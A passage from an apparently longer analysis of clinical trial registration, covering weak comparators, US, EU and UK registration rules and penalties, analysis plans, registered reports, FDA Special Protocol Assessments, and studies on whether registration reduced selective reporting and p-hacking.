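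Studies that grade the comparators give more direct evidence. Aimar, Caglio and colleagues (2023), in *Analysis of the adequacy of control arms in oncology randomised clinical trials*, checked 387 late-stage cancer trials against the guidelines and evidence available at the time. They judged 43 control arms (11%) to be weak, 24 from the start and 19 because a better treatment arrived during enrollment. The control arm was weak from the start in 9.3% of company trials and 1.9% of academic ones. According to Zhang and colleagues' summary of the same trials, 77% of those with a weak control arm had positive results, compared with 51% of the others. We would expect this gap if weak comparators make positive results more likely, although companies may also differ from academics in other ways that raise their success rate.

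### Who can object

The skeptical doctor found that the migraine trial's plan and report both named placebo as the comparator. If a good migraine drug already existed, that choice might have been the trial's worst flaw, and comparing the two documents would not have revealed it. Registration discloses the comparator before anyone knows the result, but it doesn't rule out a bad one, so someone still has to recognize the problem and have the power to act on it.

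Zhang and colleagues took the details of 453 Chinese cancer trials from a public government register and compared each control arm with the treatment guidelines in force when an ethics committee first approved the trial. They judged 60 of the control arms (13%) to be weak. Of those 60 trials, 48 had no published results when the team searched for them. Registration hadn't prevented the weak control arms, but it had allowed outsiders to spot those 48 without waiting for an article.

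Ethics committees had approved every trial. The Declaration of Helsinki, medicine's main code of research ethics, generally calls for testing a new treatment against the best proven one. In 46 of the 60 cases, the relevant guideline was at least three months old when the committee approved the trial, so the committee could have known about it. Planned enrollment in the trials was 18,610 patients in mainland China. Zhang and colleagues suggest that committees lack clear, shared criteria for judging a comparator. Their sample contains only approved trials, so it can't show how many weak designs the committees sent back.

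Regulators can refuse to approve a drug, and some agree on a trial's design with the company in advance. They sometimes object to a comparator. In February 2022, an FDA advisory committee opposed approval of sintilimab, partly because its trial had used chemotherapy as the control. More often the drug is approved. Hilal and colleagues examined 122 trials behind the FDA's cancer approvals from mid-2014 to mid-2019, all designed to show that a drug was better than its comparator. They judged 31 of the control arms (25%) to be weak by the standards of a year before enrollment began. Only three of the 31 seemed to reflect what was available outside the United States. One approval was later reversed, after another trial failed to show that the drug was better than its comparator.

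Germany's Federal Joint Committee chooses the existing treatment that each new drug will be judged against. *Comparator choice in clinical trials of cancer drugs and recommendation categories*, a 2026 study, applied the committee's choices to 110 uses of cancer drugs that the FDA approved between 2010 and 2024. For 35 of them (32%), at least one group of patients had been in a trial with an inappropriate comparator, and for 30 (27%), at least one group had been in a trial with no comparator. Some of these trials may have missed the German standard only because their sponsors designed them for regulators elsewhere.

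Appropriate comparators have become less common in European drug approvals, at a time when trial registration was already routine. *The use of appropriate, inappropriate and no comparators in efficacy trials*, another 2026 study, reports that the share of newly approved drug uses with an appropriate comparator for at least one group of patients fell from 78% in 2011–2012 to 39% in 2023–2024. Much of the decline seems to come from a growing number of approvals based on trials with no comparator.

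There is little sign that the experts who write treatment guidelines mark an approved drug down because its trial used an inappropriate comparator. The National Comprehensive Cancer Network, an American alliance of cancer centers, recommended every drug use covered by the 2026 study of FDA approvals. It gave its highest rating to an average of 46% of patient groups in trials with an appropriate comparator and 40% of those in trials with an inappropriate one. For trials with no comparator, the average was only 3%.

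Heres and colleagues proposed that a company planning a head-to-head trial ask its competitor to suggest the dose of the competitor's drug and how fast to raise it. The competitor usually knows its own drug best and has the strongest motive to object to an unfair dose. Companies seldom cooperate even that much. Of the 319 trials in Flacco's study, only three were jointly funded by two companies whose drugs were being compared.

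## What trial registration requires and what it leaves open

Lawmakers created the first public lists of clinical trials to help patients join trials. The lists became a check on companies only after a scandal over unpublished results, and the rules still reflect both purposes.

### From patient directory to legal duty

In 1988, Congress ordered a database of AIDS trials because patients without a good treatment wanted access to experimental ones. A 1997 law extended this requirement to trials for all serious or life-threatening diseases. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, opened ClinicalTrials.gov in February 2000.

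The 1997 law required sponsors to register what a patient would want to know: the trial's purpose, who could join, where it was taking place and whom to call. Sponsors didn't have to name the outcomes they would measure, so readers couldn't use an entry to check whether those outcomes were later switched. The law also had no penalty of its own, and at first most company trials were missing from the database.

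In June 2004 New York's attorney general, Eliot Spitzer, sued GSK for fraud over paroxetine. He said the company had run at least five trials of the drug in children and adolescents and published only one, Study 329. The complaint quoted an internal document that advised staff to manage the release of the data to limit commercial damage. GSK denied wrongdoing and settled in August for $2.5 million, a small sum for a company of its size. It also agreed to post summaries of its trial results online.

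Two weeks later, the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose members included the *New England Journal of Medicine*, *JAMA* and *The Lancet*, announced that its journals would stop publishing unregistered trials. A sponsor starting a trial after July 1, 2005 would have to register it, with its primary and secondary outcomes, before the first patient enrolled. Sponsors of trials already under way had until September 13, 2005 to register them.

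Sponsors responded within months. Zarin, Tse and Ide, who worked on ClinicalTrials.gov, reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that the registry grew from 13,153 trials in May 2005 to 22,714 in October. Companies filled in the primary outcome field for 76% of the trials they added in those months, but what they wrote was often vague.

The editors could get sponsors to register trials this quickly because companies need articles in leading journals to persuade doctors to prescribe their drugs, and the academics who run the trials need them for their careers. One journal acting alone might have lost papers to its rivals, but a sponsor could not easily avoid all of the leading journals. Enforcement also took little effort, since an editor only had to ask for a registration number and check its date.

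The threat was even stronger because a sponsor had to decide whether to register before it knew the result. A sponsor that skipped registration could not fix the mistake later if the trial turned out well, and filling in a form took little effort compared with losing the chance to publish a major article. The threat had less force once a trial had failed, because a company that no longer wanted to publish would not be hurt by a refusal, and the editors' policy did not require anyone to release results.

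Congress addressed that gap in September 2007. The new law required registration of most drug and device trials beyond the earliest stage, made outcomes a compulsory field, and introduced a duty to report results, with fines for noncompliance. A 2016 rule spelled out the details and extended the duty to report results to products the FDA had not approved, for trials finishing from January 18, 2017. Without that extension, a company that abandoned a drug after a failed trial could have withheld the results.

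### One trial under the US rule

eCFR, the government's online code of regulations, has the rule's current text in *Clinical Trials Registration and Results Information Submission* (2016). NIH's amendment, *Clinical Trials Registration and Results Information Submission* (2024), made only technical changes. The rule covers drug trials that are past phase 1 (the first small safety studies) and have a link to the United States, such as an American trial site.

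The migraine trial would fall under it. Suppose the first patient enrolls on April 6 and the last patient's week-12 visit is on November 30 of the following year.

| Event | Date | Duty under the US rule |
|---|---|---|
| Company registers the trial | March 3, year 1 | Register by April 27, 21 days after the first patient enrolls |
| First patient enrolls | April 6, year 1 | Update the start date within 30 days |
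| Recruitment closes | September 7, year 2 | Update the recruitment status within 30 days |
| Last week-12 visit | November 30, year 2 | Enter the completion date and the actual number of patients within 30 days |
| Company publishes its article | March, year 3 | None |
| Results fall due | November 30, year 3 | Submit results, protocol and analysis plan |

The company must describe each arm, including what the control patients receive, and say how it assigns patients and who is kept unaware of the assignment. It must also enter the planned number of patients, the main criteria for joining, and the name of every primary and secondary outcome, along with how and when it will measure each one. For a drug trial, the NIH then has 30 days to publish the entry.

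The 21 days of grace mean that a company can comply with American law and still break the editors' rule, which requires registration before anyone enrolls. In this trial the difference hardly matters, since no patient reaches week 12 in the first three weeks. It would matter for a pill meant to stop a migraine attack within two hours. A company could have results from dozens of patients before it had to name an outcome. (Many AI evaluations would be over long before such a deadline.)

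The company can edit its entry while the trial is running. The rule requires it to update most fields at least once a year, and it doesn't need permission to change the primary outcome. If it changes week 12 to week 8 after seeing the data, the current entry will show week 8 and match the article. The NIH must keep every earlier version public, though, so the skeptical doctor can see what the company changed and when if she opens the record's history.

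Results are due one year after the primary completion date, when the last patient is examined for the primary outcome. The company must then report every primary and secondary outcome for which it collected data, and label any outcome it added afterwards as post hoc. In Study 329, the company would have had to report the four missing secondary outcomes and label the four unplanned ones as post hoc.

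The rules on harms would have helped less. Sponsors must list all serious adverse events and all deaths, but they may leave out other types of event that affect 5% of patients or fewer in every arm, much as Keller and colleagues did. They must group events by organ system but also name and count each type separately, so including headaches in the same group could no longer obscure the psychiatric harms. Sponsors can still choose the names, and an entry for "emotional lability" would probably satisfy the rule.

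A company can delay reporting results if it states before the deadline that it is seeking approval for the drug or may do so later. It can then generally wait until 30 days after the FDA approves the drug. The delay may last up to two years from the date of that statement, so the results could remain private for three years after the last week-12 visit. The NIH can also grant extensions for good cause, and the health department can waive the requirement in extraordinary circumstances.

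### Who can punish a failure

The sponsor is responsible for all this unless it has passed the duty to the trial's lead investigator. The FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* page about noncompliance describes how the agency enforces the rule. The FDA first sends a private warning, called a pre-notice, and reviews the trial's entry again. If the problem remains, it can issue a public notice of noncompliance, which gives the sponsor 30 days to correct the problem before it risks a fine. The agency can also seek a court order or a criminal prosecution.

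The maximum fine is $15,107 for all violations in one proceeding, plus up to $15,107 for each day a violation continues after the 30-day period. HHS's *Annual Civil Monetary Penalties Inflation Adjustment* (2026), a rule from the US health department, set these figures in January. They did not rise again that year because a government shutdown had left the White House budget office without the inflation figure it needed, according to OMB's *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026*.

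If the migraine company ignored a notice for a year, it could owe the initial fine and 335 daily fines, or about $5.1 million. That would be a serious expense for a small company, but it is well under 1% of the cost of developing a typical approved drug. The same rule allows a fine of $377,701, 25 times the initial fine, for one violation of the FDA's requirements on studies after approval.

Universities that depend on public money have a second reason to comply. If a grantee hasn't submitted the required information for a trial that the health department helped fund, the department must give the grantee 30 days to correct the failure. If the grantee still doesn't comply, the department must withhold the rest of the grant or future ones.

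The only recent change in the United States has been in enforcement. In March 2026 the FDA reminded more than 2,200 companies and researchers of their duty to report results (FDA, 2026). It followed up in October with noncompliance letters to two companies, Duchesnay and Addex (Russo, 2026). As written, though, the penalties apply only to what a sponsor submits to the government, so a company that keeps its registry entry in order and then publishes an article with a different primary outcome has not broken the registration rule.

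### Europe and Britain

The European Union's database of drug trials opened in 2004 to regulators only, and the EU made part of it public in 2011. A newer regulation has applied since January 2022, and since the end of January 2025 it has covered every drug trial still running in the EU.

This regulation makes registration part of getting permission to run a trial. A sponsor applies through a single online system to run the trial in one or more member states, and the public register draws on that application. The sponsor therefore can't lawfully enroll patients before registering. The system also includes phase 1 trials, which the American rule excludes.

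European sponsors must submit a summary of results within a year of the trial's end, whatever the outcome, and a version that lay readers can understand. Penalties for failing to do so vary by country because each member state sets its own, but the regulation requires them to be effective, proportionate and dissuasive.

Britain left the EU before the new system started. British ethics committees had for years made registration a condition of approval, and new regulations made it a legal duty on April 28, 2026. A sponsor must register a drug trial publicly before recruiting the first participant, publish a summary of results within 12 months of the trial's end, and offer participants a summary in plain language.

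Since 2008, the Declaration of Helsinki has called for trials to be registered before the first participant is recruited, and British and European law now require this too. American law does not, but most American sponsors that hope to publish in a major journal still have to meet that standard.

### One outcome, scored four ways

The migraine company did more than American law requires when it filed its analysis plan on March 3. A sponsor can wait to file the plan until it submits its results, which in this trial could be eight months after the article. It can also wait until then to disclose the margin in a non-inferiority trial. In the meantime, the public may have only the outcome's name, measure and timing.

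Suppose the company had submitted only the compulsory fields, and that the primary outcome read "monthly migraine days reduced by at least half; time frame: 12 weeks". Two careful analysts could read this differently. One might compare the month before the trial with the last four weeks of treatment, while the other might compare it with the average month over all 12 weeks, because they think patients care about the whole period. Each would also have to decide whether to count patients who dropped out as not improved or leave them out.

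Suppose all 400 planned patients enrolled, and 22 dropped out on the pill and 14 on placebo. The pill works quickly but its effect fades a little, so a few more patients meet the target over the whole period than in the last month.

| Period | Dropouts | Improved on pill | Improved on placebo | Gap in points | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last four weeks | Not improved | 92 of 200 (46%) | 80 of 200 (40%) | 6 | 0.23 |
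| Last four weeks | Left out | 92 of 178 (52%) | 80 of 186 (43%) | 9 | 0.10 |
| All 12 weeks | Not improved | 99 of 200 (49.5%) | 80 of 200 (40%) | 9.5 | 0.06 |
| All 12 weeks | Left out | 99 of 178 (56%) | 80 of 186 (43%) | 13 | 0.02 |

All four analyses fit the registered outcome, but only the last is statistically significant at the 5% level. As with desvenlafaxine, the result is significant only when both choices are made together. A company that tried all four analyses and reported the last could truthfully say that it had not changed its primary outcome.

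A third open question would double the number of analyses to eight, though their results would be heavily correlated. One such question is whether a headache counts as a migraine if a painkiller stopped it within an hour.

### Publishing the analysis plan

Companies can settle these questions in an analysis plan, which most already write. Under E9, a guideline that drug regulators and companies agreed on in 1998, statisticians should finish the plan before anyone learns which patients received which treatment. E9 also recommends formally recording the date the plan was finished and the date the treatment assignments were revealed.

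A 2019 addition to E9 addresses the ambiguity in the table more directly. It asks sponsors to define an *estimand*, an exact statement of the effect the trial is trying to measure. An estimand specifies the patients, the treatments being compared, the measurement, the figure that will summarize the difference, and how to treat events such as a patient stopping the drug. An analysis that leaves out dropouts estimates a different effect from one that counts them as failures, and the sponsor has to state which effect it is estimating.

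A sponsor can finish a plan on time without being able to prove it, as the dispute over GSK's plan for Study 329 showed. Under the 2016 rule, GSK would have had to submit the plan with its results and put a date on the cover page. But the sponsor writes that date, so readers have to trust it unless someone outside the company received the plan at the time. The sponsor may also redact trade secrets and confidential commercial information.

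Some sponsors avoid this problem by posting the plan on ClinicalTrials.gov early or publishing it in a journal before the unblinding. Anyone can then check the analysis against a plan dated by the registry or journal rather than by the sponsor. But only the risk of embarrassment holds the sponsor to the published plan. No regulator fines a sponsor for departing from it, and a journal editor can ask for an explanation or reject the article, but the sponsor can still submit it elsewhere.

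Sponsors also have reasons for finishing the plan late. During a long trial, statisticians may discover that a questionnaire is often incomplete or that many patients are taking another drug, and they can adjust the plan before they know which patients received which treatment. Sponsors can publish a plan early and still make these changes, provided that each revision has its own public date.

### Registered reports

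Registered reports go further by rewarding researchers for committing to a plan in advance. The psychology and neuroscience journal *Cortex* introduced the format in 2013, and several hundred journals have since adopted it in some form. *BMC Medicine* began accepting registered reports of clinical trials in 2017.

The journal reviews the paper twice. In the first stage, the researchers submit their question, methods and analysis plan before they have results, and reviewers can ask for changes, such as a stronger comparator, while the study can still be changed. If the editors are satisfied, they promise to publish the study whatever it finds. In the second stage, after the study, reviewers check that the researchers followed the plan and that their conclusions fit the data. The researchers can add unplanned analyses but must label them.

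The journal's promise is conditional, and editors may reject the finished paper if the researchers departed from the plan without permission or if the study failed quality checks that both sides had agreed on in advance. For example, a check for assay sensitivity might be whether a treatment already known to work produced its usual effect.

The agreement binds both sides, but only on publication. The journal can't reject a study because its result is dull or unwelcome, and the researchers lose their guarantee of publication if they switch outcomes. The researchers can still withdraw the paper and try another journal.

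Registered reports do seem to lead to more negative results being published. Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021) compared 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 ordinary articles and found that the first hypothesis was supported in 44% of the registered reports and 96% of the others. Some of that gap may exist because many registered reports repeat earlier experiments that the researchers had reason to doubt.

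Registered reports remain rare among company drug trials. A sponsor that has already negotiated its trial design with regulators and ethics committees may not want journal reviewers to reopen it, and waiting for the first review could delay enrollment. A journal's promise to publish even a failed trial also matters less to a company than to an academic who needs publications.

### Special Protocol Assessment

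A drug company cares more about the regulator's decision than a journal's, and it can ask for part of that decision in advance. The 1997 law that led to ClinicalTrials.gov also allowed the FDA and a sponsor to agree in writing on the design and size of a trial meant to show that a drug works, through a procedure called a Special Protocol Assessment.

Before the trial begins, the sponsor sends the FDA its full protocol with specific questions, such as whether placebo is an acceptable comparator, whether success on the primary outcome would support approval, and whether the analysis plan deals properly with dropouts. The agency aims to answer within 45 days. If the two sides agree, they put the agreement in writing. FDA staff can later reopen the agreed points only if the sponsor consents or if a substantial scientific issue, essential to judging the drug's safety or effectiveness, emerges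 after the trial has started.

The agreement mainly binds the FDA. A sponsor can still change its trial, but it loses the protection if it does so without the agency's consent. The agency also doesn't promise to approve the drug, since approval still depends on the data. The FDA keeps the correspondence confidential while the drug is in development, so the skeptical doctor would typically learn of an agreement from the company's announcement and couldn't read the agreement's terms.

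The FDA has used the exception for new science. It had an agreement with the drug company Amarin for a trial of Vascepa, a purified fish oil, in patients who were taking statins and still had high triglycerides, a type of fat in the blood. Amarin followed the agreed plan, and the trial achieved its primary outcome, a fall in triglycerides. But in October 2013 the FDA withdrew from the agreement because large trials of other drugs had cast doubt on whether lowering triglycerides in such patients prevented heart attacks.

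Amarin was already running a larger trial, also under an agreement, that counted heart attacks, strokes and similar events. These were about a quarter less common with the drug than with the placebo, and the FDA approved the wider use in 2019. Critics still argued that the mineral oil in the placebo capsules might have harmed the control patients and so exaggerated the drug's benefit. FDA reviewers concluded that any such effect was too small to explain the result.

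## Whether registration changed what trials report

If registration works, published trials should have become less favorable to drugs since the journal editors' 2005 rule. In some fields they have, but registration may not be the cause, because journals, funders and lawmakers changed several other practices in the same years. Nobody has run an experiment that required a random half of trials to register. Researchers have instead compared older trials with newer ones, company trials with other trials of the same drugs, and trials registered on time with those registered late.

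### Large heart trials before and after 2000

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) reports the largest change. It covers 55 trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease that the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI), a branch of the NIH, funded between 1970 and 2012. Each trial cost more than $500,000 a year. Researchers publish nearly all trials of this size, so unpublished failures can't have distorted the results much.

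| | Published before 2000 | Published in 2000 or later |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 30 | 25 |
| Benefit on the primary outcome | 17 (57%) | 2 (8%) |
| No significant effect | 12 | 22 |
| Harm | 1 | 1 |
| Registered before publication | 0 | 25 |

If the true success rate had stayed the same, a gap this wide would arise about once in 2,000 times. Kaplan and Irvin suspect that registration contributed, because it made investigators name their primary outcome in advance. Of the 25 later trials, 12 found a significant benefit on some other measure of heart health. If investigators had been free to make one of those measures the primary outcome, almost half of the trials could have reported a success, and the later results might have looked much like the earlier ones.

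They considered other explanations. Tougher comparators would make success rarer, but 60% of the earlier trials and 64% of the later ones used a placebo. Companies were still involved, contributing money or drugs to 23 of the 25 later trials. Better-run trials should detect more benefits. A shortage of promising new drugs seems an unlikely cause, because nearly all the trials tested treatments that researchers had already studied.

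Kaplan and Irvin could not rule out every explanation other than registration. Ordinary care for heart patients has improved, which leaves a new treatment less room to help. Outside investigators had initiated most of the earlier trials, whereas the institute took a direct part in nearly 80% of the later ones, and it may prefer questions on which experts are undecided.

The trials also measured different things. About half of the earlier ones had a surrogate, such as blood pressure or the width of an artery, as their primary outcome, compared with four of the later ones. This difference doesn't explain the drop, because benefits also fell among trials that counted clinical events such as deaths, heart attacks and strokes, from 7 of 14 to 1 of 21 (a few trials are hard to classify). However, the 25 later trials weren't all independent. Five of them tested hormone treatment in women, and if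 hormones don't protect the heart, those five are closer to one failure than to five.

The dates are a bigger problem for the theory that registration caused the change. Kaplan and Irvin count a trial as registered if it entered ClinicalTrials.gov at any time before publication, and 18 of the 25 later trials had started before the registry opened in 2000. The results of two of them came out that same year. Of the 25 trials, 13 were published before 2005, when neither American law nor the leading journals required anyone to name an outcome in a registry. Only one of those 13 showed a benefit, so the successes had nearly disappeared before the requirement that supposedly explains their decline. Some investigators may have named their outcomes voluntarily, and the institute may have held them to their protocols, but a public registry can't have had much to do with that.

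Kaplan and Irvin say their study can't establish a cause, so the 57% and 8% figures are best read as describing what happened at one public funder.

### The same two drugs under different sponsors

Commercial trials may succeed more often because companies test better drugs or choose weaker comparators, so a high success rate doesn't show that the sponsor affected the result of a given comparison. Oostrom (2024), in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, avoids this problem by comparing trials that tested the same two drugs but had different sponsors.

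The drug company Wyeth, for example, introduced the antidepressant Effexor in 1993 and then paid for trials comparing it with Eli Lilly's Prozac. Effexor did better in 12 of the 14 trials that Wyeth alone funded, but in only one of the three with other funding. If Effexor is the better drug, it should do better whoever pays. Wyeth can't have got better results by choosing a weaker drug for comparison either, because every trial used Prozac.

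Trials of paroxetine against placebo show how the calculation works. The figures are the average shares of patients who responded to treatment.

| | Paroxetine | Placebo | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trials with the maker's involvement | 47% | 31% | 16 |
| Trials without it | 25% | 23% | 2 |

The maker's involvement goes with an extra 14 points of apparent benefit. Oostrom pooled comparisons of this kind from 509 published double-blind trials of antidepressants and antipsychotics, using a regression that is roughly

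*y* = *β* × *S* + *G* + controls

Here *y* is how much better a drug did than the placebo, or than the weakest drug in its trial if there was no placebo. *S* is 1 if the drug's maker was involved and 0 if it wasn't, and *G* is a separate baseline for each drug in each pairing. Because of *G*, the regression compares Effexor's results against Prozac only with its results in other trials against Prozac. The aim is to estimate *β*, the sponsorship effect.

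The sponsorship effect was 0.17, in units of the typical spread between groups of patients in different trials, or about half the average advantage of 0.35. Turner's effect sizes use the spread between individual patients, so the two can't be compared. A drug had a 24% chance on average of significantly beating the others in its trial, and that chance was 10 percentage points higher if its maker was involved. The sponsorship effect was larger, at 0.25, for pairs of drugs that only companies had tested, which makes sense because each side in those trials had a product to sell.

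Some of the sponsorship effect could come from how sponsors run their trials, since two trials of the same drugs can still use different doses. Oostrom found that trials of the same pair of drugs were similar in dose, length, size and severity of illness whoever paid for them, and that adjusting for such features barely changed the result. She estimates that these features explain 4% of the effect, but the margin of error extends to 45%, so she can't rule out that unfair doses of the kind Heres and colleagues described play a substantial part.

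Unpublished trials seem to matter more. Trials involving the drug's maker were much more likely to be published if the drug had done well, while other trials showed hardly any such relationship. Oostrom used the results of 77 unpublished trials to estimate how the sponsorship effect would change if every trial were public.

| Assumption about unpublished trials | Fall in sponsorship effect |
|---|---|
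| The 77 known ones are the only ones | 20% |
| Each of the 77 stands for four | About 50% |
| For every trial in the whole sample, published or not, sponsors ran four | About 90% |

The figure of four comes from the registry. Of 163 suitable antidepressant trials that sponsors registered between 2006 and 2010, only 23% had results in Oostrom's data. The 90% figure depends on strong assumptions, because it counts each known unpublished trial 19 times and assumes that the unseen trials resemble the known ones. Some of the registered trials may also never have finished. A safer conclusion is that missing trials explain at least a fifth of the effect and possibly most of it.

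The sponsorship effect fell by about 70%, from 0.22 in trials published up to 2005 to 0.07 in later ones. The fall is statistically significant, but the estimate is so imprecise that the true fall could have been anything from slight to complete. The effect was close to zero among trials with a ClinicalTrials.gov number, but only 12% of the trial groups in the sample came from such trials, and the difference between trials with and without a number is just short of significance at the 5% level.

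Oostrom concludes that registration "may be effective" against sponsorship bias, and the caution is justified. The effect of sponsorship declined gradually and kept declining after 2007, when Congress began requiring that results be reported. Turner's update on newer antidepressants found that companies were also becoming more willing to publish failures in those years. Registration may have encouraged that, since a company can't easily deny that a trial exists when anyone can look it up. But the lawsuits over paroxetine and the new law could have encouraged it too.

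### Results that just clear the significance line

Suppose the migraine company's first analysis gives a *p* value of 0.06. The company then has a strong reason to try another analysis or leave the result out, which it would not have if the first analysis had given 0.04. If many companies behave this way, results that just miss the 5% level will become scarce and results that just reach it common.

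Honest results shouldn't show that pattern. Some drugs work well and others don't work at all, so *p* values will vary a lot, but nothing in nature makes 0.049 much more common than 0.051. Researchers can therefore plot thousands of results and look for a sudden jump at the line. (The method needs a numerical line that everyone shares, which AI developers' capability thresholds, being written in words, don't provide.)

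In the preprint *Preregistration and Credibility of Clinical Trials*, Decker and Ottaviani (2023) applied this test to 4,810 mid-stage and late-stage drug trials whose sponsors had reported results to ClinicalTrials.gov. They counted a trial as preregistered if it was registered on or before its start date, as 3,604 were. The other 1,206 were registered late, some of them within the 21-day grace period allowed by US law.

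The researchers converted each *p* value to a *z* score, which rises as *p* falls and equals 1.96 at the 5% level. In the late-registered trials, primary outcomes were 54% more common just above 1.96 than just below it. The preregistered trials showed no significant jump. Neither group had a jump for secondary outcomes, which is consistent with manipulation because sponsors gain much less from improving secondary outcomes. Most of the jump in primary outcomes came from trials registered after more than a tenth of the trial had passed.

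Sponsors that register on time may be more careful in general. In these data, they were more likely to have an independent committee monitoring the trial and to keep patients unaware of their treatment. Decker and Ottaviani therefore also used a caliper test, which counts results just above and just below the significance threshold and can adjust for other features of a trial. Among results with z-scores from 1.76 to 2.16, or *p* values of about 0.03 to 0.08, 63% of those from late-registered trials were significant, and the share was 8.6 percentage points lower for preregistered trials. Adjusting for monitoring committees and blinding made little difference.

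They also compared trials by the same sponsor, which should remove the effect of any lasting difference in honesty between companies. The gap was 9.9 points and narrowly missed significance at the 5% level. The result depends a good deal on the width of the window.

| Distance from 1.96 on each side | Results in window | Gap, all trials | Gap, same sponsor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 512 | 6.8 | 0.2 |
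| 0.15 | 786 | 9.0* | 10.3 |
| 0.20 | 1,033 | 8.6* | 9.9 |
| 0.25 | 1,327 | 6.8* | 5.9 |
| 0.30 | 1,585 | 4.6 | 3.5 |

*Gaps are in percentage points. An asterisk marks significance at the 5% level, and the counts refer to the comparison of all trials.*

Decker and Ottaviani have a reasonable argument against wide windows, which pick up real differences between drugs as well as manipulation. But they chose a width of 0.20 partly by looking at the data, and preregistration is supposed to expose such choices. To their credit, they published the results for other widths, which show that the same-sponsor result is suggestive at best.

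The sample is also unusual, because only 9.5% of eligible trials reported an exact *p* value that the test could use, and those trials were larger and better designed than the rest. Decker and Ottaviani expect that manipulation is more common in the trials they couldn't examine, which is plausible but untested.

Both methods can detect only small improvements near the significance threshold. When the migraine company tried four readings of its outcome, *p* went from 0.23 to 0.02. That moves the *z* score from 1.20 to 2.33, skipping the window the methods examine. Most of the new outcomes in Study 329 passed the threshold by a similar margin or more. A smooth curve is therefore good evidence that sponsors aren't nudging results from 0.06 to 0.04, but much weaker evidence that they aren't replacing one outcome with another.

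### Success across trial phases

An earlier paper by the same economists and a colleague, *P-hacking in clinical trials and how incentives shape the distribution of results* (Adda, Decker and Ottaviani, 2020), gives a reason not to treat every high success rate as suspicious. It also used ClinicalTrials.gov results, and found that primary outcomes were significant more often in phase III trials than in the smaller, earlier phase II trials. We would expect this pattern if companies were making results look better in the trials that matter most for approval.

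But companies also drop drugs that do badly in phase II. Suppose half of the drugs entering phase II work, and companies continue with 80% of those and 10% of the rest. Almost nine in ten drugs entering phase III will then work, so phase III will have more successes even if every company reports honestly. Adda and colleagues linked trials of the same drug across phases and found that good early results made a phase III trial more likely. This selection explained almost all of the extra phase III successes of large companies.

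It explained only part of them for small companies, whose phase III results also jumped at the 5% significance threshold. A small company's future may depend on one drug, which would give it a stronger motive to get results past that threshold, but it might also have less experienced statisticians. Across all sponsors, Adda and colleagues found no cluster of results just past the threshold. That is compatible with the later finding about late registration, since most trials in that sample had registered on time and would have hidden a problem confined to the minority that registered late.

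Every trial in the data was registered, so neither finding measures the effect of registration. But outsiders could link a drug's early and late trials only because sponsors had listed both in the same registry, which shows one use of registration.

### A bare entry or a full plan

Economists also run randomized trials. Their main American registry, which the American Economic Association opened in 2013, requires only a few basic facts. Researchers can attach an analysis plan, and about half do. This makes it possible to compare studies that were only registered with studies whose researchers also committed to an analysis plan, which is hard to do in medicine.

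*Do Pre-Registration and Pre-Analysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?* (Brodeur, Cook and colleagues, 2024) covers 15,992 test results from 314 articles in 15 leading economics journals. Of these articles, 83 reported preregistered studies, 44 with an analysis plan and 39 without. Preregistration as such made no detectable difference to the pattern of results around the significance threshold, but articles with an analysis plan had fewer suspicious results near the 5% level.

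The number of tests is one likely reason that a bare entry fails in economics but seems to help in medicine. The economics articles contained about 51 tests each, whereas the drug trials in Decker and Ottaviani's sample reported about two exact *p* values each for primary outcomes. A registry entry that names one primary outcome and one date therefore constrains a drug trial much more than a short description constrains an economics experiment. Oostrom makes the related point that economists have fewer conventions about which outcomes to use.

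Brodeur and colleagues also used a loose timing rule for economics trials. They counted a study as preregistered if it was registered before the trial's listed end date, by which time the researchers could have seen some of the data. Only 29 articles reported trials registered before they started, and their results still bunched near the 5% significance level.

The finding about plans rests on just 44 articles, and researchers who volunteer a plan may be more careful anyway. Brodeur and colleagues warn that plans might help less if journals made them compulsory, since reluctant authors could write vague ones, as some already do. They cite Ofosu and Posner, who examined 195 social science plans and judged that they weren't comprehensive enough to serve their purpose. Brodeur and colleagues ask readers to treat their own study as exploratory because they can't prove that they posted its plan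 before analyzing the data, a problem GSK also had with its plan for Study 329.

In psychology, Schäfer and Schwarz (2019) found positive results in 64% of preregistered publications, some of which were registered reports, and in 79% of others. The typical effect was less than half as large in the preregistered publications. Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, looked at registered reports alone, which are a stricter format, and found a gap in positive results of 52 points, compared with 15 in the earlier study.

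Scheel and colleagues think a plausible explanation is that registered reports reduce publication bias, false positives, or both. Their comparison can't separate the two, because the format both fixes the analysis and guarantees publication. The guarantee, which drug companies seldom have, may well explain much of the difference, since it leaves researchers little reason to withhold a failed study they could otherwise leave unpublished even after registering a plan.

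### How strong the causal case is

The medical studies point in the same direction, but no two of them measured quite the same effect. Kaplan and Irvin chose trials that are almost always published, so if registration changed their results, it did so by stopping investigators from choosing among outcomes. Oostrom used a standard outcome for each type of drug, whatever the article called primary, so her sponsorship effect has much to do with missing trials and little to do with switched outcomes. Decker and Ottaviani's jump could come from either switched outcomes or missing trials.

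However, at least one study, by Fang, Gordon and Humphreys, found no change near the significance line when it compared *p* values published in medical journals before and after the journals began to require registration. Decker and Ottaviani cite this 2015 paper, as do Brodeur and colleagues, but neither team reports that it was formally published. It still deserves some weight because it tested the editors' rule directly. It doesn't contradict Oostrom, because the rule could have reduced the number of hidden trials without changing the pattern near the significance line.

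Stricter enforcement might have produced better evidence. If the FDA had begun fining one group of sponsors years before another, economists could have compared the two groups as if in an experiment. Decker and Ottaviani say enforcement has been too weak for that. By April 2023 the FDA had issued four public notices of noncompliance and had not collected a fine. The closest substitute is Decker and Ottaviani's comparison of trials with the same sponsor. But a company might register late the same trials it handles carelessly, and carelessness would then explain both the lateness and any problems with those trials.

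Registration probably did reduce selective reporting in drug trials. The jump at the significance threshold appears in primary outcomes, where sponsors have most to gain, and is largest among the trials that registered latest. This would be an odd coincidence if registration made no difference. The size of the effect is much less certain. Oostrom's estimate is consistent with anything from a slight reduction in the problem to its elimination, and the sharp fall in successful heart trials began too early to be used to measure the effect.

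These studies also define a registered trial broadly. Decker and Ottaviani use the date of the first registry entry, so a trial registered on time still counts as preregistered even if the company replaced its primary outcome two years later.

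## How often registered trials depart from their registration

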